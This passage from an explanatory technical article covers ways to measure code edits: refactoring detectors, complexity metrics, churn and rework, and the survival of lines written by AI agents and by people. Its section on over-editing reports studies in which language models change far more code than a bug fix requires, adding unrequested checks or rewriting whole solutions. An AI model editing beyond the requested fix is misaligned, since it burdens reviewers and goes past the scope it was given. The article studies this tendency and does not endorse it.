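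An extraction restructures code, but it can also be part of a commit that adds a feature. Aalizadeh's 346,000 extractions came from 132,897 commits in 325 projects. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis report that 41% of these extractions were meant to let other code in the same commit reuse the extracted code, compared with the quarter that removed existing duplicates. In one case Tsantalis shows, a programmer added a feature by extracting the code that processes a page of courses, then writing a new loop that calls it for each page until none are left.

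Silva found that Extract Method served 11 purposes, more than any other refactoring. Moreira (2019) studied commits that mixed refactoring with other edits in 45 open-source projects, and found that programmers were more likely to add new methods when they also extracted or renamed a method.

Labelling a whole commit as restructuring because it contains a refactoring is risky. If a commit adds a 400-line feature and renames one variable, the detector can correctly report Rename Variable, and a researcher using this rule would label the commit as restructuring even though it mostly adds code. It is better to check how much of the changed code the refactoring accounts for.

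Some of the types in a detector's catalogue aren't restructuring. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis divide RefactoringMiner's types into 60 refactorings and 40 kinds of API change, which affect how other code can use a class or method. Adding a parameter introduces something that had no counterpart in the earlier code. Changing a variable's type can change the program's results, as when a whole-number variable becomes one that can hold fractions.

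Detectors also miss reorganisations that are not in the catalogue. For example, a programmer might store the coupons from Edit 3 in a dictionary so that find_coupon can look up a code directly instead of going through a list. This changes the data's layout and the function's algorithm, but a detector may well report nothing. A line or tree diff would show the edit as a deletion and an addition.

*Why We Refactor?* covered 12 refactoring types, while RefactoringMiner now detects more than 100. A newer version of the tool can therefore find more refactorings in the same commits, so a researcher comparing two periods should use the same version for both.

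### Refactoring mixed with other edits

Programmers often change refactored code again before they commit it. Negara, Vakilian and colleagues measured this in 2012 for *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories to Study Source Code*, using an Eclipse plug-in that recorded each edit as it happened during 1,652 hours of work by 24 Java developers.

Ten of the developers had used Eclipse's automated refactorings and also committed their work through Eclipse. For this group, 46% of refactored program elements, such as variables and statements, also changed in some other way before the commit. For whole methods the figure was 58%.

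Negara and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small method:

```java
int adjust(int v){            float scale(int v){
  int base = 5;                 float unit = 4.89;
  return base * v;              return unit * v;
}                             }
```

The programmer renamed the method and its variable, changed two types and made the number more precise. Every line changed except the closing bracket. Negara and colleagues think even a person would struggle to match the two versions. A detector that fails to match them would report a deleted method and a new one.

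The 46% includes elements that a developer refactored twice and elements where the other change was elsewhere in the same statement, so it is not the share of refactorings that programmers mix with new features or bug fixes. It also leaves out refactorings done by hand and comes from only ten developers. Still, it is good evidence that detectors often have to work with code that has changed in more than one way.

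The recordings also showed that, on average, 37% of changes never reached version control because the developer later changed or deleted the same code, so no detector could find them in the commits.

### Checking that behaviour is unchanged

A detector can report a refactoring even if the edit introduced a bug. Suppose Edit 1 had ended `subtotal` with `return round(total, 2)`. The other four statements would still match, so RefactoringMiner should still report two extractions. But an order of four items at 2.506 each comes to 10.024. The old invoice function multiplies this by 1.2 and returns 12.03, whereas the new one first rounds it to 10.02 and returns 12.02.

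The tool SafeRefactor tests for such mistakes. *RefModel* classes it as dynamic analysis, which means it runs the code. SafeRefactor generates tests for methods that exist in both versions, runs them on each and compares the results. A different result shows that the edit changed the program's behaviour. Matching results are weaker evidence that behaviour is unchanged, since the tests may not cover a case where it changed. In the rounding example, every test with prices in whole cents would give the same result for both versions.

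Running the code also requires both versions to work. Tsantalis cites a finding that only 38% of versions in projects' histories compile, which limits this approach for large studies of old commits.

Other researchers have tried to find faulty refactorings in Python without relying on generated tests. *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025) uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, and *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) uses language models.

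A failed check doesn't necessarily change an edit's label. Edit 1 with the rounding mistake is still a restructuring edit, though not a refactoring in Fowler's sense.

### Refactoring by AI agents

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, used RefactoringMiner to study how AI coding agents refactor. They analysed 14,998 commits, 89% of them made with OpenAI's Codex, from 1,613 open-source Java projects. RefactoringMiner found at least one refactoring in 5,789 of the commits, or 39%. They also cite a study of pull requests in which agents refactored in 24.9% of cases and people in 14.9%.

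They labelled 3,907 of the commits (26%) as explicitly intended to refactor. To qualify, a commit needed at least one detected refactoring and a message that matched one of 87 keyword patterns. The patterns include "refactor" and "simplify", but also words beginning with "add", "fix", "creat" and "chang". A commit with the message "Add coupon search" would qualify if the agent had also renamed a variable. So 26% is probably too high an estimate of how often agents set out to refactor.

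Horikawa and colleagues conclude that agents refactor more when they state the intention to do so. The 3,907 commits counted as stating it contained 32,611 refactorings, about eight each, while the other 11,091 contained 18,801, fewer than two each. However, a commit had to contain a refactoring to be counted in the first group, and most commits in the second group contained none. The 1,882 in the second group that did contain refactorings averaged about ten. A few very large commits could have raised that average, but the figures still don't show that stating the intention leads to more refactoring.

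The agents' refactorings were similar in type to those in an earlier study of human programmers. Among the 3,907 commits, 27.6% of the agents' refactorings affected only the code inside a method, compared with 24.4% for people. Variable renames made up 7.6% of the agents' refactorings and 3.3% of people's. Extract Method accounted for only 3.0% of the agents' refactorings. Counts like these can depend on a few big reorganisations. Class moves made up 5.3% of the agents' total, but nearly a third of them were in five commits.

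The agents' apparent reasons for their commits were less similar to people's. Horikawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini classify the reason for each commit and excluded 446 that it classified as bug fixes. Of the rest, 52.5% were for maintainability and 28.1% for readability. Only 1.1% were meant to remove duplication, compared with 13.7% for people.

This fits the finding in *More Code, Less Reuse* that agents produce more redundant code. But the comparison is rough, because the human figures come from a survey of Microsoft developers, while a language model inferred the agents' purposes from titles, messages and the types of refactoring. Maintainability was also a catch-all category, so it may include some commits that removed duplicates.

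Horikawa and colleagues also measured the code before and after the 3,907 commits. Refactorings that changed both a method's signature and its body, a group that includes Extract Method, reduced the size of the affected classes by a median of about 15 lines and made them somewhat less complex. Refactorings that changed only the signature had almost no effect. The median change in the number of code smells, patterns that often indicate poor design, was zero.

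When agents extracted a subclass, the median reduction in class size was 87.5 lines, but much of that code presumably moved to the new subclass. Horikawa and colleagues didn't count the total lines in each project, so we can't tell from their results whether the agents' refactoring made the programs shorter.

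## Change in cyclomatic and cognitive complexity

RefactoringMiner can't distinguish Edit 4, which removes a check, from Edit 5, which adds one. Complexity measures can, because they count decisions, which are the conditions and loops where a program can take more than one path. If the count rises, the edit has probably added a branch, and if it falls, the edit has probably removed or merged branches.

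### Cyclomatic complexity

In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) wanted a better limit on a function's size than its number of lines. He pointed out that a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive IF statements could have 33.5 million paths, far too many to test. Cyclomatic complexity counts only the independent paths, a small set whose combinations give all the others.

The calculation starts from a graph of the function. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. The complexity is:

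```
v = e − n + 2p
```

Here e is the number of edges, n is the number of nodes, and p is the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. In the old orders.py, quote_total has five nodes: `total = 0`, the loop, the check for inactive items, the line that adds to the total, and the return. Its six edges go from `total = 0` to the loop, from the loop to the check and to the return, from the check to the addition and back to the loop, and from the addition back to the loop. The complexity is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3.

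Nobody has to draw the graph in practice, because the formula reduces to a count of decisions. Suppose a function has s ordinary statements and d decisions. McCabe gives each decision a second node, where its branches rejoin, and adds an entry and an exit, for a total of s + 2d + 2 nodes. An earlier result by Mills puts the number of edges at s + 3d + 1. Therefore:

```
v = (s + 3d + 1) − (s + 2d + 2) + 2 = d + 1
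```

McCabe counted a compound condition such as `IF c1 AND c2` as two decisions, since a programmer could write it as two nested IFs, but some count it as one. Edit 5 raises the complexity of `quote_total` from 3 to 4. A shorter version that does the same job, in which the check becomes `if order.include_all or item.active:`, raises it only if the tool counts the `or`.

Shepperd (1988), in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*, describes a compromise proposed by G. J. Myers (not the Myers of the diff algorithm), which is to give both counts as a range. The range would be 3 to 4 for the shorter version and 4 to 4 for Edit 5.

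Other differences between tools are harder to spot. SciTools' *McCabe*, a manual page for a code-analysis program, lists standard, strict and modified versions of cyclomatic complexity. Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*, note that tools give different results because they count different kinds of syntax. Leaving out "and" and "or" operators changed the complexity of 1.3 million of 17.6 million Java methods and 1.5 million of 6.3 million C functions. Comparisons between versions of a program should therefore use the same tool and settings.

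### Cognitive complexity

Campbell, in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, argues that cyclomatic complexity is a good guide to how many tests a function needs but a poor guide to how hard it is to read. Campbell works for SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools, and devised cognitive complexity as an alternative. It has three rules:

- Add one for each structure that interrupts the top-to-bottom flow, such as a loop, a condition or a jump to a label.
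- Add one more for each level of nesting around the structure.
- Ignore shorthand that makes several lines readable as one.

An `else` or `elif` adds one to cognitive complexity but has no nesting penalty, according to a SciTools table based on SonarSource's white paper. Declaring a function adds one to cyclomatic complexity but nothing to cognitive complexity.

Campbell compares two methods that both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. One adds up prime numbers using a loop (1), a second loop inside it (2), a condition inside both (3) and a jump to the outer loop (1), so its cognitive complexity is 7. The other uses a `switch` to turn a number into a word. A `switch` counts only once however many cases it has, so this method's cognitive complexity is 1.

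In `quote_total`, the loop adds 1 and the check inside it adds 2, for a total of 3. Edit 4 removes the check, which lowers the total from 3 to 1. Edit 5 adds an `elif`, which raises it from 3 to 4.

### Combining the functions

Both measures apply to one function at a time. An edit can change several functions, so the results need combining, usually as a sum, mean, maximum or figure per line. McCabe's formula gives the sum if p is the number of functions. The table shows the result of each method for the five edits. It covers all files in each edit and excludes blank lines from the line count.

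| Version | Cyclomatic complexity of each function | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Per line | Cognitive sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old file | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Edit 1, merge duplicates | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.67 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Edit 2, move a function | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Edit 3, delete one function, add another | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Edit 4, remove a check | 3, 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.45 | 4 |
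| Edit 5, add a condition | 3, 4 | 7 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.50 | 7 |

An edit can seem to change complexity under one method but not another. Edit 1 lowers the sum slightly and the mean by almost half, but leaves the maximum and the figure per line unchanged. Only Edit 5 changes the maximum, and only Edit 4 changes the figure per line.

Edit 2 and Edit 3 have the same values in every column. The deleted quote_total and the new find_coupon each have one loop and one condition, so replacing one with the other changes complexity in the same way as moving quote_total to another file. The two edits also have the same line counts (+6/−7), so line counts and complexity together can't distinguish a move from a deletion plus an unrelated addition.

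The cyclomatic sum, which is the number of decisions plus the number of functions, falls by one in both Edit 1 and Edit 4. Edit 1 removes two decisions and adds a function, while Edit 4 removes one decision. Counting decisions and functions separately would distinguish the two edits. The cognitive sum also distinguishes them, because it doesn't include the number of functions.

Shepperd gives a formula for what happens when a programmer moves code into a new function. If the new function has complexity v and u places call it:

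```
new sum = old sum + 1 − (v − 1) × (u − 1)
```

For Edit 1, this is 6 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 5. If the file had contained only invoice_total, u would have been 1 and the sum would have risen from 3 to 4. Shepperd calls it "bizarre" that dividing a program into simpler parts should make it more complex overall. An ordinary extraction can therefore look additive to someone labelling edits.

Sums for whole classes have the same problem. *Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class* (2024) found a correlation of 0.79 across 862,517 Java classes between a class's complexity and its "response for class", the number of methods that a call to the class can set off. A class's total complexity therefore partly reflects how many methods it has.

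The mean can mislead in the opposite direction, because it can fall when an edit only adds code. If somebody adds five one-line functions to the old orders.py, the sum rises from 6 to 11, but the mean falls from 3 to 1.57.

### Edits that complexity detects and misses

Complexity is most useful for edits that wrap existing code in a new branch, which also occur in patches by language models. Suppose somebody puts the loop of `quote_total` inside `if order.items:`. Git counts +4/−3 because the loop is re-indented, but cyclomatic complexity rises by one whatever the whitespace settings. Cognitive complexity rises by three, one for the new condition and one each for the loop and the check inside it, because both are now nested one level deeper.

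Straight-line code has no effect on either measure. McCabe lists this as a property of cyclomatic complexity, which he wanted to depend only on a program's decisions. An edit can add or delete 200 lines of calculations inside a function without changing either measure. Changing `item.active` to `not item.active` also leaves cyclomatic complexity the same, although it reverses which items count towards the total.

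Complexity can also fall when a programmer only reorganises the code. A function that looks up a tax rate with ten conditions, one for each country, has a cyclomatic complexity of 11. If the programmer replaces the conditions with a dictionary lookup, the complexity falls to 1. The edit is arguably restructuring, since all ten rates are still there, but a drop of ten looks like a large removal. Shepperd cites a similar argument by Humphreys, that decision tables need about as much testing as the conditions they replace.

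When subclasses replace conditions, the change in complexity depends on the measure. Suppose a function calculates delivery charges with an `if`, three `elif` branches and an `else`, and a programmer replaces it with five subclasses that each have a one-line method. The cyclomatic sum stays at 5, but the maximum for a single function falls from 5 to 1, and the cognitive sum falls from 5 to 0.

### Does complexity say more than line count?

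Critics have long argued that cyclomatic complexity is an indirect way of counting lines. Shepperd concluded that for a large class of software it was "no more than a proxy for" lines of code. In over a third of the studies he reviewed, line count predicted outcomes such as errors and development time better than cyclomatic complexity did.

*Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) reaches the same conclusion. It compares counts of decisions and executable lines to noisy temperature readings in Fahrenheit and centigrade. The software library it studied had about one decision for every four executable lines, with an R² of 0.925. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains. However, the paper forced the line through zero, and statistics programs usually calculate R² differently in that case, which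 tends to raise it.

Landman and colleagues found a much weaker relationship in a far larger sample. Their R² was 0.40 for individual Java methods and 0.44 for C functions, which a 2017 corrigendum changed to 0.43. Most of the 33 earlier studies they reviewed had reported values above 0.5.

Pooling functions by file explains part of the gap. When Landman and colleagues summed the line counts and complexity of the functions in each file, R² rose to 0.73 for Java and 0.70 for C. A file with many functions tends to have many lines and many decisions, and differences between individual functions partly cancel out. In an earlier version of the study, Landman, Vinju and Serebrenik (2014) named pooling as the main cause of the high correlations.

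A few huge functions also weaken the relationship between length and complexity. Without the longest 0.1% of functions, R² was 0.59 for Java and 0.67 for C. The critics are therefore partly right about functions of ordinary size, but length still doesn't explain much of the variation in complexity.

In *Revisiting the debate*, Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested whether that remaining variation is useful. They measured how much each of about 730,000 Java methods from 47 projects changed over time. Many researchers divide complexity by length to remove the effect of size, but Chowdhury and colleagues found that this doesn't work because complexity per line tends to be higher in short methods. One reason is that McCabe's measure includes a constant 1, so a function without decisions has a complexity of 0.33 per line if it is three lines long and 0.03 if it is thirty.

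The study compared predictions based on size alone with predictions based on both size and complexity. Adding complexity improved the predictions, though how much depended on the outcome being predicted. This is good evidence against the claim that only size matters, but the study predicts future changes to a method and doesn't classify edits.

The change in complexity helps classify an edit only if it adds information beyond the change in length. One of the earlier studies in Landman and colleagues' review comes closer to testing this, using 13 million diffs from 278 projects in six languages, and found an R² of 0.56. The effect of pooling suggests that complexity will add the least information for large commits, where the sum covers many functions, and the most for small edits inside one function. In the five examples, Edits 1 to 4 all have a net line delta of −1, but only Edits 1 and 4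 lower the cyclomatic sum.

### Over-editing by language models

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) use cognitive complexity to study whether language models change more code than a bug fix requires. They took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with solutions and tests, and put one or two small faults into each solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. They kept a problem only if the faulty version failed its tests. The smallest repair was known in advance because it reverses the faults. Half of these repairs change a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none changes more than two lines.

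They measured each model's repair in two ways:

```
excess edit      = d(model's version, faulty version) − d(correct version, faulty version)
added complexity = cognitive complexity of model's version − that of correct version
```

Here d is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. For example, if a faulty function has 100 tokens and needs one replaced, the correct repair has a distance of 0.01. If a model replaces ten tokens and adds 20, the distance is 30/120, or 0.25, and the excess edit is 0.24. Added complexity is measured against the correct version, so a model isn't penalised for restoring a missing check.

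The models got two versions of the request, a plain one to fix and complete the function and a longer one that added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows some results for models using reasoning, with the plain request before the arrow and the longer one after it. The last two columns are averages over repairs that passed the tests.

| Model | Repairs that passed (%) | Excess edit | Added complexity |
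|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91 → 93 | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.11 → 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86 → 88 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.09 → 0.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 86 → 87 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86 → 88 | 0.14 → 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76 → 77 | 0.27 → 0.22 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82 → 83 | 0.30 → 0.16 | 1.02 → 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 71 → 79 | 0.44 → 0.23 | 3.83 → 2.18 |

The models differ widely, and newer ones have come out since. In one task, a one-line change was enough to pass all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, mostly to check and clean up the input.

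With the plain request, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost equal excess edits, but Gemini added about ten times as much complexity. Qwen's extra changes must have been mostly rewording or straight-line code, while Gemini's included more new branches. Excess edit alone can't show whether a change was additive, because it also counts renamed variables and rewritten statements.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the 530 passing repairs with an excess edit of at least 0.5, which came from five models. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again in a different way instead of repairing the existing code, though a repair could have both labels. So the most excessive repairs were often rewrites as well as additions.

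Three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of repairs without knowing which models had written them. Excluding ties, excess edit matched the majority's choice of which repair was easier to review in 95% of cases, and added complexity matched it in 73%. In a separate check of 100 repairs with a high excess edit, 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and four were unclear.

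When models were asked for minimal edits, the average excess edit across the study's 50 combinations of model and settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131. Added complexity fell by 27%, and the share of repairs that passed rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. One of the exceptions was Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning. Its edits became smaller, but its added complexity rose from 0.08 to 0.16. Reasoning had no consistent effect on over-editing.

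Zhu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller edits. The model wrote several repairs for each fault, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. A repair that passed the tests scored 0.1 minus its excess edit, and one that failed scored −0.2. A working repair with an excess edit above 0.3 therefore scored lower than one that failed.

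They tested the model on kinds of faults that were not in its training:

| Score used in training | Repairs that passed (%) | Excess edit | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 73.5 | 0.189 | 0.68 |
| Tests and excess edit | 78.2 | 0.050 | 0.19 |
| Tests, excess edit and added complexity | 77.0 | 0.151 | 0.77 |

Including added complexity in the score made the results worse, and even added complexity itself was higher than with tests alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the measure is too coarse for small repairs. That is plausible, since many unnecessary changes add no complexity, but it doesn't explain the increase.

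Training the model to copy the correct repairs worked less well than reinforcement learning. The model trained this way fixed 93% of faults of the kinds it had seen but only 46% of faults of new kinds, and its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. Reinforcement learning left the general score almost unchanged.

The tendency toward small edits also carried over to real Java bugs. For a larger model, Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning reduced the excess edit from 0.105 to 0.074, while the share of bugs fixed stayed at about 15%.

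## Churn and the age of the code that changes

The measures so far apply to one edit at a time, while churn measures track changes to a program over weeks or months. "Churn" can mean change volume, the number of lines that change in a given period, or rework, the share of newly written lines that are soon rewritten or removed. Both come up often in arguments about AI and code quality, but neither shows whether an edit is additive, subtractive or restructuring.

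### Change volume

In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (2005), Nagappan and Ball tested whether the amount of code changed predicts defects. They compared Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack, a bundle of updates. The code had 44.97 million lines and compiled into 2,465 binaries (program files). For each binary, they counted churned lines (added or changed) and deleted lines, then calculated eight relative measures. The last column shows how closely each measure's ranking of the binaries matched their ranking by defects per thousand lines, where 1 is a perfect match.

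| Measure | Formula | Rank correlation with defect density |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | churned lines / total lines | 0.88 |
| M2 | deleted lines / total lines | 0.80 |
| M3 | files churned / number of files | 0.87 |
| M4 | number of changes / files churned | 0.29 |
| M5 | weeks of churn / number of files | 0.73 |
| M6 | (churned + deleted lines) / weeks of churn | 0.37 |
| M7 | churned lines / deleted lines | 0.29 |
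| M8 | (churned + deleted lines) / number of changes | 0.26 |

"Weeks of churn" is the total time that programmers had the files open for editing.

Together, the eight measures predicted defect density far better than the raw counts did, with an R² of 0.811 compared with 0.052. A classifier trained on two thirds of the binaries correctly classified 735 of the other 820 (90%) as fault-prone or not.

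This is good evidence that heavily changed parts of that system had more defects, but the measures may be weaker predictors than they appear. M1, M2 and defect density all have the number of lines as their denominator, which can create a correlation by itself. Nagappan and Ball don't give the share of binaries that were fault-prone, so it's unclear how much better 90% is than always guessing the more common answer.

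M7 comes closest to measuring an edit's shape. Nagappan and Ball reasoned that new features add far more lines than they delete, so a high M7 suggests new development. If a changed line counts as one addition and one deletion, as it does in Git, M7 is 3 for Edit 5, 0.5 for Edit 4 and 0.86 for each of Edits 1 to 3. Like the deleted share, it doesn't distinguish Edits 1 to 3 from one another.

Total volume is an even weaker indicator of whether an edit adds, removes or restructures code. Adding 1,000 lines, deleting 1,000 lines and moving 500 lines to another file all have a gross change of 1,000 lines.

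Nagappan and Ball expected a high deletion rate to go with more defects, but Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, treat it as a sign of possible refactoring or restructuring. Deleting an unwanted feature would also raise the rate.

### Rework and the two-week rule

Rework has a simple general formula, in which w is the length of the window in days:

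```
rework share = lines rewritten or removed within w days of being written / lines written
```

GitClear uses a two-week window. Harding and Kloster count a line as churned if its author pushed it to the project's repository and somebody reverted or substantially revised it within that time. GitClear measures churn separately from its line operations, so the same line can count as both added and churned. Harding and Kloster report churn as a percentage of all changed lines, not of lines written, so their figures aren't directly comparable with results from the formula above.

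### Finding a line's age with blame

To measure rework, a researcher needs to know when somebody wrote each changed line. The command `git blame` finds this in the project's history. It compares the latest version of a file with the one before and attributes any added lines to the latest commit. It then repeats this one version further back for the remaining lines, until every line has a commit. For a deleted line, the researcher runs blame on the last version that contained it. The line's age is the time between the commit that blame finds and the edit that deletes the line.

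Moving code can reset its age. Suppose `quote_total` was three years old when Edit 2 moved it to quotes.py. By default, blame attributes all six lines to the move. If someone deletes quotes.py a week later, a tool that relies on those dates will count the deletion of three-year-old code as rework. With the `-C` option, blame can trace the function back to orders.py.

Reformatting has the same effect. Edit 4 changes only the indentation of the line that adds to the total, but blame gives that line a new date unless blame is set to ignore whitespace. If a formatter also changes the line breaks, the project can keep a list of its reformatting commits and set blame to skip them.

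*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much the tracking method matters, using 276,314 lines that agents and people had added to open-source projects. One tracker followed moves and renames and ran blame in reverse, which finds the last commit in which a line still exists. It counted 29.0% of the human-written lines as changed during the study. Another tracker kept checking the line number where each line had started, and it counted 64.5%. Inserting a line near the top of a file shifts everything below it, which the second tracker can wrongly count as a change.

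A manual check of 299 lines confirmed that the second tracker was unreliable. Only about 36% of the changes it reported were real, compared with about 99% for reverse blame. Reverse blame missed about 7% of the real changes, often because the file contained an identical line elsewhere, as orders.py does.

### Why rework doesn't give the shape

An edit's rework share depends on what happens to its lines later, so it can't be calculated when the edit is new. The age of the lines that the edit deletes is available immediately, but it describes the old code rather than how the edit changed it.

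Rework also doesn't distinguish clean-ups from corrections. Suppose a programmer wrote `invoice_total` a year ago, copied it on Monday to make `quote_total`, and merged the duplicates on Thursday with Edit 1. In Git's default diff, five of the seven deleted lines are three days old, so they count as rework. If the programmer had instead deleted `quote_total` on Thursday because the shop had never wanted quotes, that subtractive edit would also count as rework.

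Harding and Kloster describe churned code as "either incomplete or erroneous" when its author pushed it. GitClear has since softened this view. In *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, Harding (2026) writes that churn can also come from indecision about the product and is far from an "unalloyed signal of bad code".

### The same branch, commit by commit and squashed

Programmers often work on a branch, a separate series of commits that they later merge into the main version. Some projects squash the branch's commits into one before merging, which can change the measurements a great deal.

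Suppose a programmer adds 100 lines in a new file on day 0, deletes 60 of them on day 10, and moves 20 of the remaining 40 to another new file on day 20. The labels in the table are based on the deleted share, with cutoffs of 40% and 60%. This share excludes lines that the diff shows as moved.

| What is counted | Added/deleted | Net | Gross | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 commit | +100/−0 | +100 | 100 | additive |
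| Day 10 commit | +0/−60 | −60 | 60 | subtractive |
| Day 20 commit | +20/−20 | 0 | 40 | restructuring |
| All three added up | +120/−80 | +40 | 200 | additive |
| Squashed branch | +40/−0 | +40 | 40 | additive |

Squashing the branch leaves its net delta at +40 but reduces gross change from 200 lines to 40. The squashed diff omits the 60 deleted lines and shows the 20 moved lines as new lines.

The label therefore depends on the period examined. Week by week, the work is additive, then subtractive, then restructuring, but over the three weeks as a whole it is additive.

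The rework share also depends on the window. For the 100 lines added on day 0, the share is 0% with a one-week window and 60% with a two-week window. With a three-week window, it stays at 60% if the tool follows moved lines and rises to 80% if the tool counts a move as a removal. If the programmer had deleted the 60 lines on day 15, they wouldn't count as rework under GitClear's rule. After squashing, the rework share is 0% for any window unless somebody changes the 40 lines after the merge.

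### What this means for AI agents

An agent that commits after every step leaves its corrections in the branch's history. One that tries several versions and commits only the last will appear to have much less churn, even if it did the same work.

Published studies use both methods. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) defines a pull request's churn as additions plus deletions summed over its non-merge commits, which would be 200 for the branch above. Popescu and colleagues use the totals for the pull request as a whole when its author first opened it, which would be 40 if that happened after the third commit.

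One solution is to start counting when the branch is merged, as Rahman and colleagues do. They take all the lines that a merged pull request added to the main branch and count only later changes to them. Most of their pull requests had no separate merge commit, because the projects had squashed or rebased the branches. Counting from the merge treats agents with different commit habits alike, but it leaves out everything the agents rewrote before then.

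### GitClear's figures

In Harding and Kloster's data, churn rose from 2020 to 2023, with the largest increase in 2023. The data also include the age of the lines that programmers updated or deleted.

| Year | Churned lines (% of all changed lines) | Revised lines under two weeks old (%) | Revised lines one to two years old (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.3 | 65.9 | 3.6 |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 66.7 | 3.8 |
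| 2022 | 4.0 | 64.7 | 4.4 |
| 2023 | 5.5 | 71.3 | 3.0 |

The churn and code-age columns are hard to reconcile. Deleted and updated lines made up 26.6% of changes in 2023. If 71.3% of those lines were under two weeks old, they would account for about 19% of all changes, more than three times the churn figure. Churn excludes small revisions and lines that their authors revised before pushing, which may explain part of the gap.

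Harding and Kloster report a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use. But they assumed the Copilot figures and had only a few yearly data points, so almost any two rising trends would have correlated strongly. They projected churn of 7.1% for 2024. In 2026, Harding told LeadDev that churn had increased "only somewhat" in the newest data.

Those data show a much larger change for old code. Edits that remove or update code last touched more than 12 months ago have fallen by 74% since 2023. GitClear calls such edits "legacy refactoring", but the definition includes deleting an old feature or fixing an old bug, so the drop doesn't show that restructuring in particular has declined. Some of the drop could also come from a change in the mix of projects, since a project less than a year old has no code that old to edit.

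Harding's January 2026 study compares programmers by how much they used AI, using 2,172 developer-weeks of data from companies between September and December 2025, including usage data from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Non-users churned 9 lines a week, regular users 87 and "power users" 173, although the last group was small. Harding reports that regular users had 9.4 times the churn of non-users and 4.2 times the output.

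Harding attributes most of the output gap to differences between the programmers, and lists three confounders:

- Senior engineers often adopt AI tools early. They also prototype more and push code with less review.
- Startups adopt new tools first, and the median startup programmer pushes 89% more lasting code than the median programmer at a large company.
- Programmers use AI more in weeks when they are already productive, for example when building new features or making sweeping upgrades.

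Harding found that regular users' output was only about 25% higher than their own a year earlier. The 9.4-fold gap in churn comes from comparing different people, and the same confounders probably inflate it. Prototyping, for instance, involves writing code and soon replacing it.

Commit frequency may be another reason. Regular users made 22.5 commits a week, compared with 4.3 for non-users. If they also pushed their work more often, more of their intermediate versions would have been visible to GitClear.

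### How long agent-written code survives

Several independent studies have tested whether agent-written code is short-lived. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects for at least five months after each merge. Its hazard ratio compares how likely agent-written and human-written lines are to change at any given moment if they haven't changed yet. The ratio was 0.83 when every pull request had equal weight, meaning that agent-written lines were 17% less likely to change at any given moment. There was no clear difference when every line had equal weight.

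Rahman and colleagues use an invented example to show why weighting matters. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others each add ten lines that nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91% when weighted by line and 1% when weighted by pull request.

Generated and third-party files can distort the results even more. When they were included, the share of human-written lines that changed rose from 30.1% to 50.3%, while the share for agent-written lines hardly changed.

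The same group's data also allow a rough check of GitClear's two-week window. In the first 14 days after a merge, 9.6% of human-written lines changed. The figure was 8.3% for agents that developers supervise, such as Copilot and Codex, and 12.0% for Devin, which works more independently.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines in 182 projects and found no clear overall difference between agent-written and human-written lines either (hazard ratio 1.11, margin of error 0.85 to 1.45). In the raw figures, 75.8% of agent-written lines survived, compared with 65.6% of human-written lines, but the agents' lines were generally newer and so had less time to change.

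However, Xia and Miller found that agent-written lines were 49% more likely to change in a corrective commit, such as a bug fix. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the estimate's uncertainty range runs from 5% to 112% and the result depends on classifying each commit's purpose. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the result changed depending on which classifier they used.

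Two other studies reached opposite conclusions, partly because they treated the size of an edit differently. Popescu and colleagues found that human commits were more likely than agent commits to keep every added line for up to three weeks. But agents often made larger changes, which have more lines that could later change. The median pull request was 376 lines for Claude Code and about 60 for people.

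*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) divides the number of follow-up commits by the size of the pull request, which favours large edits. Claude Code's median score was 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people. Without the division, the difference was negligible.

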